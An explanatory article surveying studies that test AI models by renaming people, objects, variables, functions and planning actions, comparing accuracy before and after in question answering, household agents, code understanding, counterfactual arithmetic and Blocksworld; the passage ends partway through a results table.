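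| Question set | Original | Name from a public list | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 81.2% | 78.8% | 76.9% |
| Natural Questions | 64.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| HotpotQA | 60.0% | 54.9% | 49.5% |
| SearchQA | 69.5% | 50.2% | 23.6% |
| TriviaQA | 73.4% | 50.4% | 25.4% |

The researchers trained a separate BERT model for each set, which probably explains the difference. For the first three sets, people had marked the answers in the passages. For SearchQA and TriviaQA, a program had paired questions with web text that contained the answer but didn't always support it. A model trained on such pairs can't rely on reading the passage, so it does better by learning, for example, that Jack Higgins is a likely answer to any question about a British author.

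BERT also did better with names common in the United States, scoring 54.6% on the SearchQA questions about people, compared with 46.2% with Chinese names. Siro and Ajayi (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, substituted African names and found that people's names were the hardest and that larger models were more robust. By contrast, Yan and colleagues had found that place names were the hardest and that model size made little difference.

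In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) made a similar-looking change, but their purpose was to test whether a model would answer from the passage or from memory. They took a passage saying that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, changed "Germany" to "Taiwan", and asked whom the US fought in the First World War.

Only the change by Yan and colleagues is a renaming test. If "Ashvith" replaces a person's name throughout a story, it becomes that person's name, and the right answer is still the same person. Replacing "Germany" with "Taiwan" turns the passage into a false claim about Taiwan, because "Taiwan" still refers to Taiwan. A model that answers "Germany" has ignored the passage and is right about the war, but it hasn't failed to recognise Germany under another name.

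By this standard, some of Yan and colleagues' swaps are doubtful. Replacing one real country with another brings in a different place with its own associations, which may be one reason models did worst on places. Random letters avoid this problem but look less like a name.

Longpre and colleagues counted only questions that the model had answered correctly before they substituted a different answer in the passage. Their main model, T5 from 2020, gave the substituted answer about half the time or less after training on Natural Questions, and kept the remembered one up to 20% of the time. After training on a set of news questions, it kept the remembered answer up to 75% of the time. Larger versions relied more on memory. On questions similar to the training data, memory's share of the answers that matched either the passage or memory rose from under 15% in the smallest version to at least 50%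 in the largest.

The same researchers also tested true renaming, in which they replaced the answer with an alias, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". They counted either name as correct, but T5 gave some other answer at least 15% of the time. This figure overstates the problem, because 40% of a sample of 40 such answers were the right answer in a different form. Human checkers also found that only 80% of the alias swaps still had a clearly correct answer.

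Recent models follow a passage much more readily. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a single false sentence before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had already given their own answer in the conversation, these rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. When the prompt told them to use their own knowledge, the five models in the study followed the false sentence between 6% and 71% of the time. The result depends largely on how the model interprets the task, which is another reason not to treat it as a test of names.

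Familiar names still help recent models answer questions about a text, however. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) rewrote 100 Wikipedia introductions with invented people, places and organisations. They tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions that could be answered from the text. All nine did significantly worse on the invented versions when a question required reasoning and its answer had changed. The largest drop on any type of question was 15.7 points. The models rarely gave the answer from the real article, so they weren't simply reciting it. But the researchers also changed dates and numbers, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the names.

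*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) tests models on questions about insincere politeness between characters. Its renaming test covers 508 of these questions, from 170 scenes. The researchers gave every character a pseudonym, kept the dialogue, ranks and relationships unchanged, and removed questions that depended on a name. Four models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, lost 3.5 to 9.7 points on average across two sets of pseudonyms. With 508 questions, the smallest drop could be due to chance, but the largest is very unlikely to be. A model trained specially for the task kept its accuracy. The models ran with reasoning mode off, so the drops might be smaller in normal use.

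### Finding a book when asked for a novel

An agent acting in an environment has to connect a name with an object in front of it. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests this in ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent explores through text. The agent reads what is in view, chooses actions such as opening a drawer or taking a book, and has up to 50 steps to finish a task.

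The researchers rewrote each of 226 instructions in 29 ways, producing 6,554 new versions. "Put a book in sidetable" could become "set a book in the sidetable", which rewords only the action, or "put a hardcover book in the accent side table", which adds words but keeps the original ones. It could also become "put a novel in the end table", which replaces the words for both objects. The house, its contents and the labels the agent saw there stayed the same.

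They tested five general models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, released in 2024 and 2025. They also tested two small Qwen2.5 models before and after reinforcement learning, in which an agent practises the tasks and learns from its successes. The practice instructions always used the household's own labels. PPO, GRPO, GiGPO and StraTA are reinforcement learning methods. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over the different ways of describing the action.

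| Model | Object words unchanged | Words added | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3 24B | 76.5 | 72.0 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.5 | 72.9 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 22.5 | 19.7 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 73.5 | 67.5 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 68.4 | 66.2 | 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GiGPO | 89.2 | 86.8 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, StraTA | 89.6 | 85.5 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, StraTA | 84.4 | 71.3 | 7.0 |

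Synonyms lowered performance far more than any other change. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with GiGPO beat a general model more than three times its size with the original words, but completed barely a quarter as many tasks as the larger model with synonyms.

The losses in percentage points were much larger after reinforcement learning. But with synonyms, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model also failed on 80% of the tasks it could otherwise do, compared with 71 to 86% for the trained versions. Reinforcement learning slightly raised the model's success rate with synonyms, but it mostly taught a skill that depended on the exact words.

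The models could usually match synonyms to the right objects when asked directly. When Kim and colleagues listed all 82 object labels in ALFWorld and asked which one a synonym referred to, the 7-billion-parameter models chose correctly almost 80% of the time, and reinforcement learning hardly changed this. But the models often failed to make these matches while acting. With the target in view, the trained agents picked it up in over 90% of steps if the instruction used its label, but in 20 to 56% if the instruction used a synonym.

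Some of this hesitation is reasonable. An agent that is asked for a novel and sees a book can't tell whether an unopened drawer contains something labelled "novel". In the list test, the list showed that no such label existed. "Novel" and "book" also refer to the same object only because of what this house contains, since not every book is a novel. Human checkers judged that 97% of a sample of 328 rewritten instructions kept their meaning, and the exceptions included "cackleberry" for an egg.

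Kim and colleagues account for this uncertainty with a separate program, which finds the visible object whose label is closest in meaning to the word in the instruction. The program then estimates the probability *p* that an unseen object would be a worse match. If *k* places remain unexplored, the chance that the current match stays the best is *p* to the power *k*. With *p* = 0.9, this is 12% when 20 places are left and 81% when two are left. As this chance rises, the program becomes more likely to replace "novel" with "book" in the instruction.

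The GiGPO version's success rate with synonyms rose from 12.1% to 57.6% without any change to the agent. This is strong evidence that the word, not the task, was the main obstacle. Immediately replacing the word with the closest visible label achieved only 41.9%. It also cut success with unchanged object words from 89.2% to 62.5%, because the program often chose the wrong object before the right one had appeared. Asking the agent at each step which object the word meant achieved only 23.9%.

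### Common and scientific names of species

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, compares a photograph with several captions and picks the best match. In *Prompting Scientific Names for Zero-Shot Species Recognition*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave it captions with either scientific names, such as "Lepus timidus", or common English ones, such as "mountain hare". Accuracy was two to five times higher with the common names.

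The researchers attribute CLIP's failure to the rarity of scientific names in the captions it learned from. English names can also contain a hint. A model that has never seen the name "mountain hare" can still look for a hare, but "Lepus" helps only if the model has learned that word. CLIP may never have learned what many of the scientific names refer to, so its failure is probably more like Pythia-12B's trouble with initialisms than the household agents' trouble with synonyms.

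## Renamed variables and functions in program code

Programmers choose names, or identifiers, for their variables and functions, and the program's text usually shows what each name refers to. If a model's input includes the code that sets a variable's value, the model doesn't need to have encountered that variable's name before. CLIP, by contrast, could not infer from a caption what "Lepus timidus" refers to.

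### Why consistent renaming can't change what a program does

These three Python functions do the same thing:

```python
def largest(prices):
    best = prices[0]
    for price in prices:
        best = max(best, price)
    return best

def f0(v0):
    v1 = v0[0]
    for v2 in v0:
        v1 = max(v1, v2)
    return v1

def add_up(scores):
    total = scores[0]
    for score in scores:
        total = max(total, score)
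    return total
```

Given the list [4, 9, 2], each function returns 9, the largest number. The names in `largest` describe what it does, and those in `f0` are neutral. The names in `add_up` are misleading, because they suggest that it returns the sum, 15.

Consistent renaming, also known as alpha-renaming, replaces an identifier everywhere in a program. Python uses a variable's name only to find the value stored under it. If every `best` becomes `v1`, and no other variable in the function already has that name, each `v1` refers to the same value as before, so every step of the calculation gives the same result for any input. This is a stronger guarantee than an expert can give when reviewing swapped drug names. Researchers can also check the renaming automatically. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) did this for their set of renaming tests, Face/Off, by confirming that each program's structure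 was identical apart from the names.

The new name must not already be in use. In `largest`, `price` already stands for the current item, so renaming `best` to `price` would make the function return the last number, 2. Every occurrence of a name must also get the same replacement. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) contrasts consistent renaming with choosing a random replacement at each occurrence, which destroys the links between where a variable gets its value and where it is used. A model that fails on such a scrambled program is missing information about what the program does.

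Some names are unsafe to change even consistently. Python defines `max`, so a program that calls it `v3` will crash unless an added line says that `v3` means `max`. Other files may call a function by its name. Some programs also use reflection, which means that they look up their own variables or functions by a name stored as text, and a tool that renames the variable but not the text breaks the lookup. (Swapping the meanings of built-in functions such as `max` and `min` is a different kind of test, because a familiar name then has a new referent.)

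A safe renaming preserves a program's behavior, but it can change the answers to some questions about the program. All three functions return 9 for [4, 9, 2]. But only the names in `largest` indicate that the numbers are prices, so a model that sees `f0` can't be expected to describe it as finding the highest price.

### Losing a clue and following a false one

A neutral name only removes a clue about what the code does, but a model may follow a misleading name even when the code contradicts it.

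Shen and colleagues designed Face/Off, released in September 2026, to separate these effects. They rewrote programs using three kinds of names: names similar in meaning to the originals, placeholders such as `func0` and `var1`, and names from a different, randomly chosen program. They did not change external names.

The models had four tasks: deciding whether a description matched a program, finding the program that matched a description, summarising a program in a sentence, and completing a program from its first few lines. In another version of the matching task, the model had to choose between the correct description and a description of the program that had supplied the misleading names. The table gives per cent accuracy with original names, placeholders and misleading names, in that order. All four models date from 2024.

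| Model | Does the description match? | Which of two descriptions? | Complete the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 78.3 / 67.6 / 57.2 | 92.8 / 81.4 / 52.4 | 66.9 / 65.4 / 55.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.0 / 87.6 / 70.6 | 98.6 / 98.6 / 73.3 | 62.2 / 58.3 / 40.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5 / 85.3 / 73.1 | 99.0 / 98.6 / 78.7 | 86.2 / 89.4 / 57.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.3 / 79.7 / 67.9 | 99.0 / 99.0 / 76.1 | 88.2 / 83.9 / 73.2 |

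In the yes-or-no matching task, half of the descriptions were wrong, and the models almost always rejected those. Nearly all of the errors caused by renaming were rejections of correct descriptions. GPT-4o-mini accepted 76.5% of the correct descriptions with the original names, 59.5% with placeholders and 39.2% with misleading names. The fall in its overall accuracy, from 88.3% to 67.9%, therefore understates how much the names affected its judgment.

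Asking models to choose between two descriptions shows whether false names mislead them in a particular direction, because the wrong description is always of the program that the false names came from. Placeholders made almost no difference to the three stronger models on this task. They could evidently tell from the code alone which description fitted better, so their lower scores with placeholders in the yes-or-no task probably reflect caution. Some of that caution is reasonable, since a description may mention a purpose that only the original names revealed. With misleading names, the three models chose the false description 21 to 27% of the time, and GPT-3.5-turbo did so almost half the time. This is strong evidence that the false names steered the models, because the same code with placeholders gave them little trouble.

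When a program had another program's names, the models' summaries were closer to the other program's description than to a random one, but closest to the correct description. Renaming a function lowered summary scores more than renaming one of its variables, even though the function's name usually appeared only once.

The size of the drop in the summary scores is less informative, because Shen and colleagues measured quality by how many words a summary shared with a reference description. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 18.8 with the original programs and 15.0 with placeholders. It also scored 15.0 when the programs kept their original names but had all their tokens shuffled at random. The score therefore depends mostly on whether a summary uses the right vocabulary.

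Misleading names have a large effect in program search, but the models tested there are of a different kind. The score is 100 if the right program always comes first in the results and 50 if it always comes second. OpenAI's text-embedding-3, which converts texts into lists of numbers for comparison, scored 91.5 with original names, 72.2 with placeholders and 47.2 with misleading names. GraphCodeBERT, a small model trained on how data flows through programs, fell from 94.0 to 45.8.

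Completion is the least convincing of the four tasks, since the models didn't see a description of the problem they were supposed to solve. In one example, the original function calculated how far numbers lie from their average. When the function was renamed `even_odd_count`, GPT-3.5-turbo completed it with code that counted even and odd numbers. The researchers count this as an error, and the code does fit badly with the existing first line, which computes an average. But a programmer who types `even_odd_count` presumably wants a function that counts even and odd numbers, so changing the name arguably changes the right answer.

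### When the answer is in the surrounding lines

In another experiment, Shen and colleagues asked for the type of a variable, such as number, text or list. They chose 317 variables whose type a reader could work out from nearby code. For example, a variable that starts as an empty list and has items added to it is a list under any name. They replaced each variable's name with a placeholder or with a name that suggested the wrong type.

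The effect of renaming nearly disappeared. GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6% with the original names, 79.5% with placeholders and 84.9% with misleading names. The scores for GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3.1-70B changed by less than 3 points, and none of the three models' scores differed statistically significantly from those with the original names. Shen and colleagues conclude that names have less influence when the nearby code is enough to determine the answer.

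That is plausible, but the experiment also differed from the main tests by changing only one variable's name instead of all the eligible names at once. Replacing all of them in the type questions too would show how much of the improvement came from each difference.

Attempts to make models ignore names had mixed results. Warning a model that the names might be wrong, and asking it to replace them with placeholders before summarising, recovered part of the lost performance for some models. Small models trained on programs with placeholders also did better with misleading names, but worse with the original ones. CodeT5's summary score rose from 11.7 to 15.0 with misleading names and fell from 22.6 to 20.9 with the originals. Some trade-off is unavoidable, since a model that ignores all names also loses the information in accurate ones.

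### Summarising a program and predicting its output

*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on summarising programs, which may need names, and on predicting a program's exact output for a given input, which doesn't. The models were GPT-4o, from 2024, and the 2025 versions of DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Coder 480B. The programs came from ClassEval, a collection of realistic Python classes with descriptive names, and LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems whose solutions mostly use short names such as `a` and `n`.

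GPT-4o rated the summaries out of 100. With ClassEval's original names, every model's summaries of whole classes averaged 86 to 88. Without those names, the average fell by 11 points for DeepSeek V3 and by almost 29 for GPT-4o. On LiveCodeBench, no model's average fell by more than 6 points, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose slightly.

One class implemented the game Minesweeper. GPT-4o recognised the game when the code had its original names, but without them it described the code line by line, as updates to a grid and its neighbouring cells. Losing names such as `MinesweeperGame` makes the task harder for anyone, but the code still contained the rules of the game, and someone who knew Minesweeper could have recognised them.

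Predicting a program's output requires only the code and the input, so names should make no difference. Le and colleagues replaced names in four ways: with placeholders, strings of look-alike characters, medical terms such as `adrenaline_fd`, and misleading names such as `compute_max` for a function that adds. They prompted the models to reason step by step. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over five attempts at each program.

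| Programs and model | Original | Placeholders | Look-alikes | Medical | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClassEval, GPT-4o | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
| ClassEval, Qwen3-Coder | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| ClassEval, DeepSeek V3 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| ClassEval, Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
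| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-Coder | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Of the 32 scores with new names, 31 are lower than the original, so renaming does seem to hurt. But the researchers kept only complex programs, 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, so the smaller drops could be due to chance. One ClassEval program is worth 2.7 points, so GPT-4o's drop from 76.6% to 70.2% amounts to two or three programs. Eight of the 31 drops are 1.5 points or less. When the scoring allowed three attempts, four of the scores with new names equalled or beat the original. Llama 4 Maverick's 15-point drop on LiveCodeBench, about 14 programs, is much harder to explain by chance.

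The look-alike names produced many of the largest drops, but these names are hard to tell apart as well as meaningless. They consist of nearly identical characters repeated many times, and a model that confuses two of them will follow the wrong variable. DeepSeek V3 lost 20.7 points on ClassEval with look-alikes but only 4.5 with placeholders, which are just as uninformative but easy to tell apart. Most of the 20.7-point drop therefore probably came from confusing similar names.

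Misleading names hurt performance less here than in Face/Off. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick did better with misleading names than with placeholders. Working through a program line by line may keep a false name from misleading a model, and ordinary words may be easier to keep track of than `var1` and `var2`.

### Old answers to new inputs

Le and colleagues suspected that the original names helped models recall memorised answers. To check, they gave each program a new input that should produce a different output from the one in the published test. A model that still gave the published output was probably remembering it. The researchers excluded programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true or false, because a model could easily give the old answer by chance.

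On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o gave the old output 13 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alikes and twice with misleading names. For Llama 4 Maverick the counts were 9, 5 and 3. DeepSeek V3 never did this on LiveCodeBench and did it twice on ClassEval, both times with the original names. Mistakes become more common after renaming, so accidental matches with the old output should have become more common too. The decline is therefore good evidence that familiar names sometimes trigger a memorised answer.

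It is much weaker evidence that memorisation explains the drops in accuracy. With misleading names, GPT-4o almost stopped giving old outputs, yet its accuracy on the published inputs fell by only 0.6 points. With look-alikes, it gave more old outputs, and its accuracy fell by 14.2 points. Llama 4 Maverick shows the same pattern. If memorised answers had been raising the scores, accuracy should have fallen most where those answers became rarest. Trouble keeping track of the variables fits these results better.

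The researchers released the renamed ClassEval programs as ClassEval-Obf so others can test models on both versions. They recommend adding new inputs as well as new names, which is sensible because new names alone don't rule out memorisation.

They also report only average accuracy, not how many answers each model lost and gained. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026), a study of statements that check circuit designs, reports how many right answers became wrong. Neutral names raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a small open model from 2024, by 9.8 points, but the model then failed 19.5% of the items it had originally got right. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's accuracy fell by only 1.0 point, but 10.2% of its right answers became wrong. The original names may have misled the models in some cases and helped them in others.

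### False names in small models

Small models can predict a function's output well when its names are neutral but still make errors when the names are misleading. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, tested seven small models on 20 short functions, with many different prompts. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family, released in January 2025, scored 63.8% with the original names, 64.2% with neutral ones and 51.8% with misleading ones. SmolLM3-3B scored 45.0%, 44.0% and 34.2%. For both models, nearly all the harm came from the misleading names, not from the loss of the original ones. With only 20 functions, a few unusually deceptive names could account for much of the difference.

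Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, looked inside four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for the effect of misleading names and comments. They wrote 45 short functions and changed a word or two in a name or comment so that it contradicted the code, for example by replacing "even" with "odd". All four models often predicted the output that the false word suggested. They kept only examples that created a conflict for at least one of the models, so the error rates would be lower for functions chosen at random.

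They then used activation patching between runs with the accurate and the false wording. In early layers, the states at the changed words influenced the answer most. In middle layers, the most influential states were at a few tokens between the changed words and the end of the prompt, and in late layers they were at the end of the prompt. Mo and colleagues found a similar path for the endings of drug names.

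The models also followed false clues when they wrote tests for a function, which is not always a fault. If a function's name indicates that it returns even numbers but its code returns odd ones, the mistake may be in the code, and a test based on the name would expose it. But when a model is asked what the code will output, the correct answer depends only on what the code does.

### A variable's role inside the model

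A model may encode what a variable does even if its answers depend too much on names. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (October 2026), Vasson, Ognev and colleagues looked for this information in five open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, including Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.5 9B. They used eleven variable roles defined by Jorma Sajaniemi, a researcher in the psychology of programming. In the function `largest`, `best` is a "most-wanted holder" because it keeps the best value found so far. A "gatherer" adds values up, and a "stepper" moves through a predictable series such as 1, 2, 3.

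The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a variable's role from the model's activations. They paired each variable that had a given role with a similar one that didn't, and scored each probe by how reliably it ranked variables with the role above those without it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

When Vasson and colleagues gave neutral names to the variables in 100 pairs for each role, the probes' average scores fell by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, to between 0.878 and 0.887. The score of a classifier given only the variable's name fell from 0.602 to 0.492, so the renaming had removed the information the names had provided. The activations must therefore carry information about the role from elsewhere in the program.

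That information could come from something other than the variable's behaviour, because the other names, the comments and familiar patterns of code stayed in place. A classifier that saw only the program text up to that point, without a language model, still scored 0.723 after the renaming. The researchers therefore also edited programs so that a variable lost its role but kept its name. In 81 to 88% of pairs, the probes gave the original a higher score than the edited version, which suggests that they respond partly to behaviour. But on yes-or-no answers, the probes still assigned the old role to about 70% of the edited variables.

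A model may not use a variable's role even if a probe can read it from the activations. Vasson and colleagues altered activations associated with a role while a model wrote code, to see whether the variables in its programs would change role. The variables often did, but the programs usually stopped working. Role changes in programs that still passed their tests were not clearly more common than with random alterations of the same kind.

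### Newer models and whole projects

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, appear to be the strongest models with published results from a pure renaming test. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) tested them on CruxEval, a public set of short Python functions whose output a model has to predict. The test replaced all the identifiers with common names from popular Python projects, which were unlikely to suit the function. Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.2% before and 98.4% after, a difference that was not statistically significant, while GPT-5.2 fell from 99.2% to 75.8%. The smaller GPT-5 Nano fell from 97.2% to 93.9%.

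GPT-5.2's drop of more than 23 points probably has little to do with names, though it looks like the most dramatic failure of a renaming test by a recent model. The model's accuracy fell about as far, to 76.4%, when the researchers rewrote the code in other ways, such as turning one kind of loop into another. It fell to 79.6% with new inputs, and to 76.2% on the original functions and inputs when the prompt asked the model to track types and consider possible crashes.

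GPT-5.2's score fell from 99% to between 76% and 80% after almost any change, so the original score may overstate its ability to predict outputs. The model may have memorised answers to the public questions, though Spiess and colleagues didn't test this. They also ran the models at their default settings, and GPT-5.2 might do better if told to reason for longer. Gemini 3 Pro's result more clearly shows that a model can predict the output of short programs almost perfectly when none of the names fits.

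Professional software projects have thousands of names spread over many files. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed names throughout whole projects, then had AI agents fix real bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test based on popular open-source software. In Django, a framework for building websites, the class `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. A program translated between the new names the agent saw and the real names in the files, so the software ran as before.

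| Model | Bugs fixed, original names | Bugs fixed, new names | Increase in actions taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 112% |

The share of bugs the agents fixed fell by 6 to 7.4 percentage points, and the agents took many more actions. When the researchers also reworded the bug reports, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it, more than 80% of the extra actions were spent searching and exploring the project. On one Django bug, an agent took 37 actions with the original project and 217 with the altered one, and submitted the same fix both times.

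The researchers attribute the drop partly to memorisation. When shown parts of the bug reports without any code, each model could supply details it hadn't been given, such as the affected file, for more than 65% of the bugs. The researchers also tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 bugs reported after its release. It fixed 19 of them (17.3%) both with and without the full set of alterations. On the older bugs, the same alterations had reduced the number it fixed by about a quarter. A similar reduction on the newer bugs would be fewer than five, which a test of this size could easily miss.

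Some of the agents' losses also come from relying on familiar names in a project, which is different from having memorised a test. A developer with years of experience in Django knows what a `QuerySet` is and where to find it, and would be slower in a copy of Django with every name changed. Testing a model on renamed versions of both famous and obscure projects, using only bugs newer than the model, would help to separate useful knowledge of a project from recall of the answers.

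Less drastic changes have smaller effects. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, on projects with a mixture of alterations that preserved the software's behaviour. Renaming local variables was only one of 14 possible alterations. Each agent ran 20 times on the original project and 20 times on altered versions. Success rates fell by at most 6.7 points, and the fall was statistically significant in 6 of 16 combinations of model, agent software and test.

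Recent models can also pass wrong names on to programmers. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, found that when Claude Opus 4.6 reconstructed code from a deliberately scrambled program, it often kept wrong names even when its comments correctly described what the code did.

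## Familiar words with new meanings and familiar puzzles with new words

A teacher who changes the apples in a word problem to plums is giving a renaming test. The answer stays the same, and the pupil doesn't have to resist any habit to get it right. Announcing that "plus" means "minus" today is not a renaming test. If the teacher then asks for seven plus three, the right answer changes from ten to four, and a pupil who is good at arithmetic may still say ten out of habit.

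Researchers have tested language models with both kinds of change, and have often taken a drop in accuracy as evidence that the models repeat familiar patterns instead of reasoning. A drop is weaker evidence of this when a word has a new meaning, because the old meaning can interfere with a skill the model does have.

### Swapped function names in Python

In Python, `len` measures the length of something and `print` displays it on the screen. A program can exchange the two names:

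```python
len, print = print, len
def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

After the first line, `print` returns the length of its argument and `len` displays its argument, so the function should continue with `len(print(x))` to display the length of `x`. The usual `print(len(x))` would display `x` itself and then crash.

In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023), Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues built 1,000 examples like this from real functions on the code-sharing site GitHub. For each one, they compared the probability a model gave to the original code, which is wrong because it ignores the swap, with the probability it gave to the same code with the two names exchanged. They first tested completion models, which continue text rather than hold a conversation, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex and Meta's OPT. Every model gave the wrong code a higher probability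 in every example, whereas guessing would be right half the time. In the GPT-3 and OPT families, this gap in probability tended to be wider for larger models.

A completion model learns to predict what programmers write, and programmers hardly ever swap `len` and `print`. It may prefer the incorrect code because the correct code is so rare, not because it can't work out what the first line does. Rarity explains the chat models' results less well, because the researchers showed them both programs and asked which was correct. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose correctly less than 4% of the time, and two Claude models from the same period did so 10 to 18% of the time.

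Scores so far below 50% mean that the models were following the old meanings, not guessing. They don't show how the models would do with names that have no old meaning. If the first line had renamed the two functions `f1` and `f2`, a model that used them correctly would evidently understand how Python assigns names, and its trouble with the swap would come from habit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues didn't run this control or test programmers, who might make the same mistake when reading quickly.

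### Addition in base 9

A counterfactual task is a familiar task with one convention changed. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) designed 11 of them for *Reasoning or Reciting?*, including chess with the knights' and bishops' starting positions swapped and a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0.

The simplest task was adding two-digit numbers in an unusual base. In ordinary base 10, 27 + 62 = 89. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and each column is worth nine times the one to its right. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine, so the adder writes 0 and carries 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, so 27 + 62 = 100. The digits look familiar, but "27" stands for a different number in base 9 than in base 10.

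A model could fail simply because it overlooked the instruction to use base 9. To check for this, Wu and colleagues also asked models which number follows a given one. In base 9, for example, 20 follows 18. The check has the same purpose as asking a model directly whether Tylenol is acetaminophen.

They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM 2, all available in early 2023, on addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. Accuracy fell sharply compared with base 10, in some cases from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks across the 11 tasks, so it had mostly understood the changed rules. Showing it up to 16 worked addition problems narrowed the gap, but a substantial one remained in bases 9, 11 and 16.

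Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the changed tasks may simply be harder. For instance, base 11 needs an extra digit, and sums in base 9 tend to be longer. By the same reasoning, base 16 should be harder than base 11, since it needs six extra digits, and base 8 harder than base 9. But all four models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing. This is good evidence that familiarity mattered, not only difficulty.

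The models still beat random guessing on most of the 11 tasks under the changed rules, so they were not purely reciting. Models that were better at the ordinary version of a task were also usually better at the changed one. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist. They expect people could adapt to the new rules given enough time, but they didn't test this.

### The dispute over altered alphabets

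If *abcd* changes to *abce*, what should *ijkl* change to? The usual answer is *ijkm*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 solved analogies like this at least as well as university students.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell objected that GPT-3 might have learned from similar puzzles in its training data. They wrote new puzzles using alphabets with some letters rearranged, and gave the altered order in the question. People still did well, but the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply. The models could usually identify the next letter in the altered alphabet, so they could follow the new order at least in part.

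Webb and his colleagues replied that the altered puzzles also require the solver to find positions in an unfamiliar list, a kind of counting that language models did badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it did about as well as people. This suggests that GPT-4's main obstacle was counting rather than analogy. The result doesn't fully answer Lewis and Mitchell, because they had asked what the models could do on their own, and the people had no software to help them.

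In a reordered alphabet, familiar letters have new neighbours, so the solver has to ignore the usual order. Lewis and Mitchell also used alphabets made of other symbols. These come closer to a renaming test, because a symbol such as % has no usual successor that the solver must ignore.

The experiments with swapped functions, unusual bases and altered alphabets all used models that are now more than two years old. Researchers would have to run the same tests on a current model before concluding that it shares the weakness.

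### Blocksworld under other names

Blocksworld is a planning task in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks. The hand holds one block at a time and can't lift a block that has another on top. A written description states what each action requires and what it changes, so a planner can solve the task whatever the actions are called.

Researchers at Arizona State University renamed the actions to test whether language models relied on these rules or on the usual meanings of the words. In their Mystery Blocksworld, for example, picking up a block is called "attack". The problems and their solutions are otherwise unchanged, so this is a true renaming test, though names like "attack" are also misleading. *PlanBench* (2022), their collection of planning tests, also includes a version that uses random strings as names. GPT-4 solved 26 of 600 problems with misleading words and 12 with random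 strings.

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested newer models on 600 problems with three to five blocks. The models included o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning models. The table shows how many problems each model solved without seeing a worked example.

| Model (2024) | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
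| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4o | 213 | 0 | – |
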